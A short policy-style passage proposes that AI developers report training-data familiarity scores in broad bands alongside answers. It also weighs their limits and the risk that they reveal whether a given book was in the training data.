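A developer that keeps its corpus secret could still help users by attaching a familiarity score to each answer. The most useful score would probably be the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, since counts of either one alone miss many errors. The developer could report this number in broad bands, such as "none", "fewer than 10" and "more than 1,000". It could also release the output of a recognition probe.

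Users could then learn from their own graded answers how much each band matters for their task. This would let a learned score treat rare and common facts differently, which page views and search counts do poorly. The bands would not help with popular misconceptions or outdated facts.

If a developer provided closeness scores, someone could submit sentences from a book and infer from the scores whether the developer had trained on it. A company facing copyright lawsuits would want to avoid this. Reporting the scores only in broad bands and limiting repeated queries would reduce this risk but not remove it. Users would also have to trust the developer's scores unless an independent auditor had enough access to the corpus to check a sample of them.
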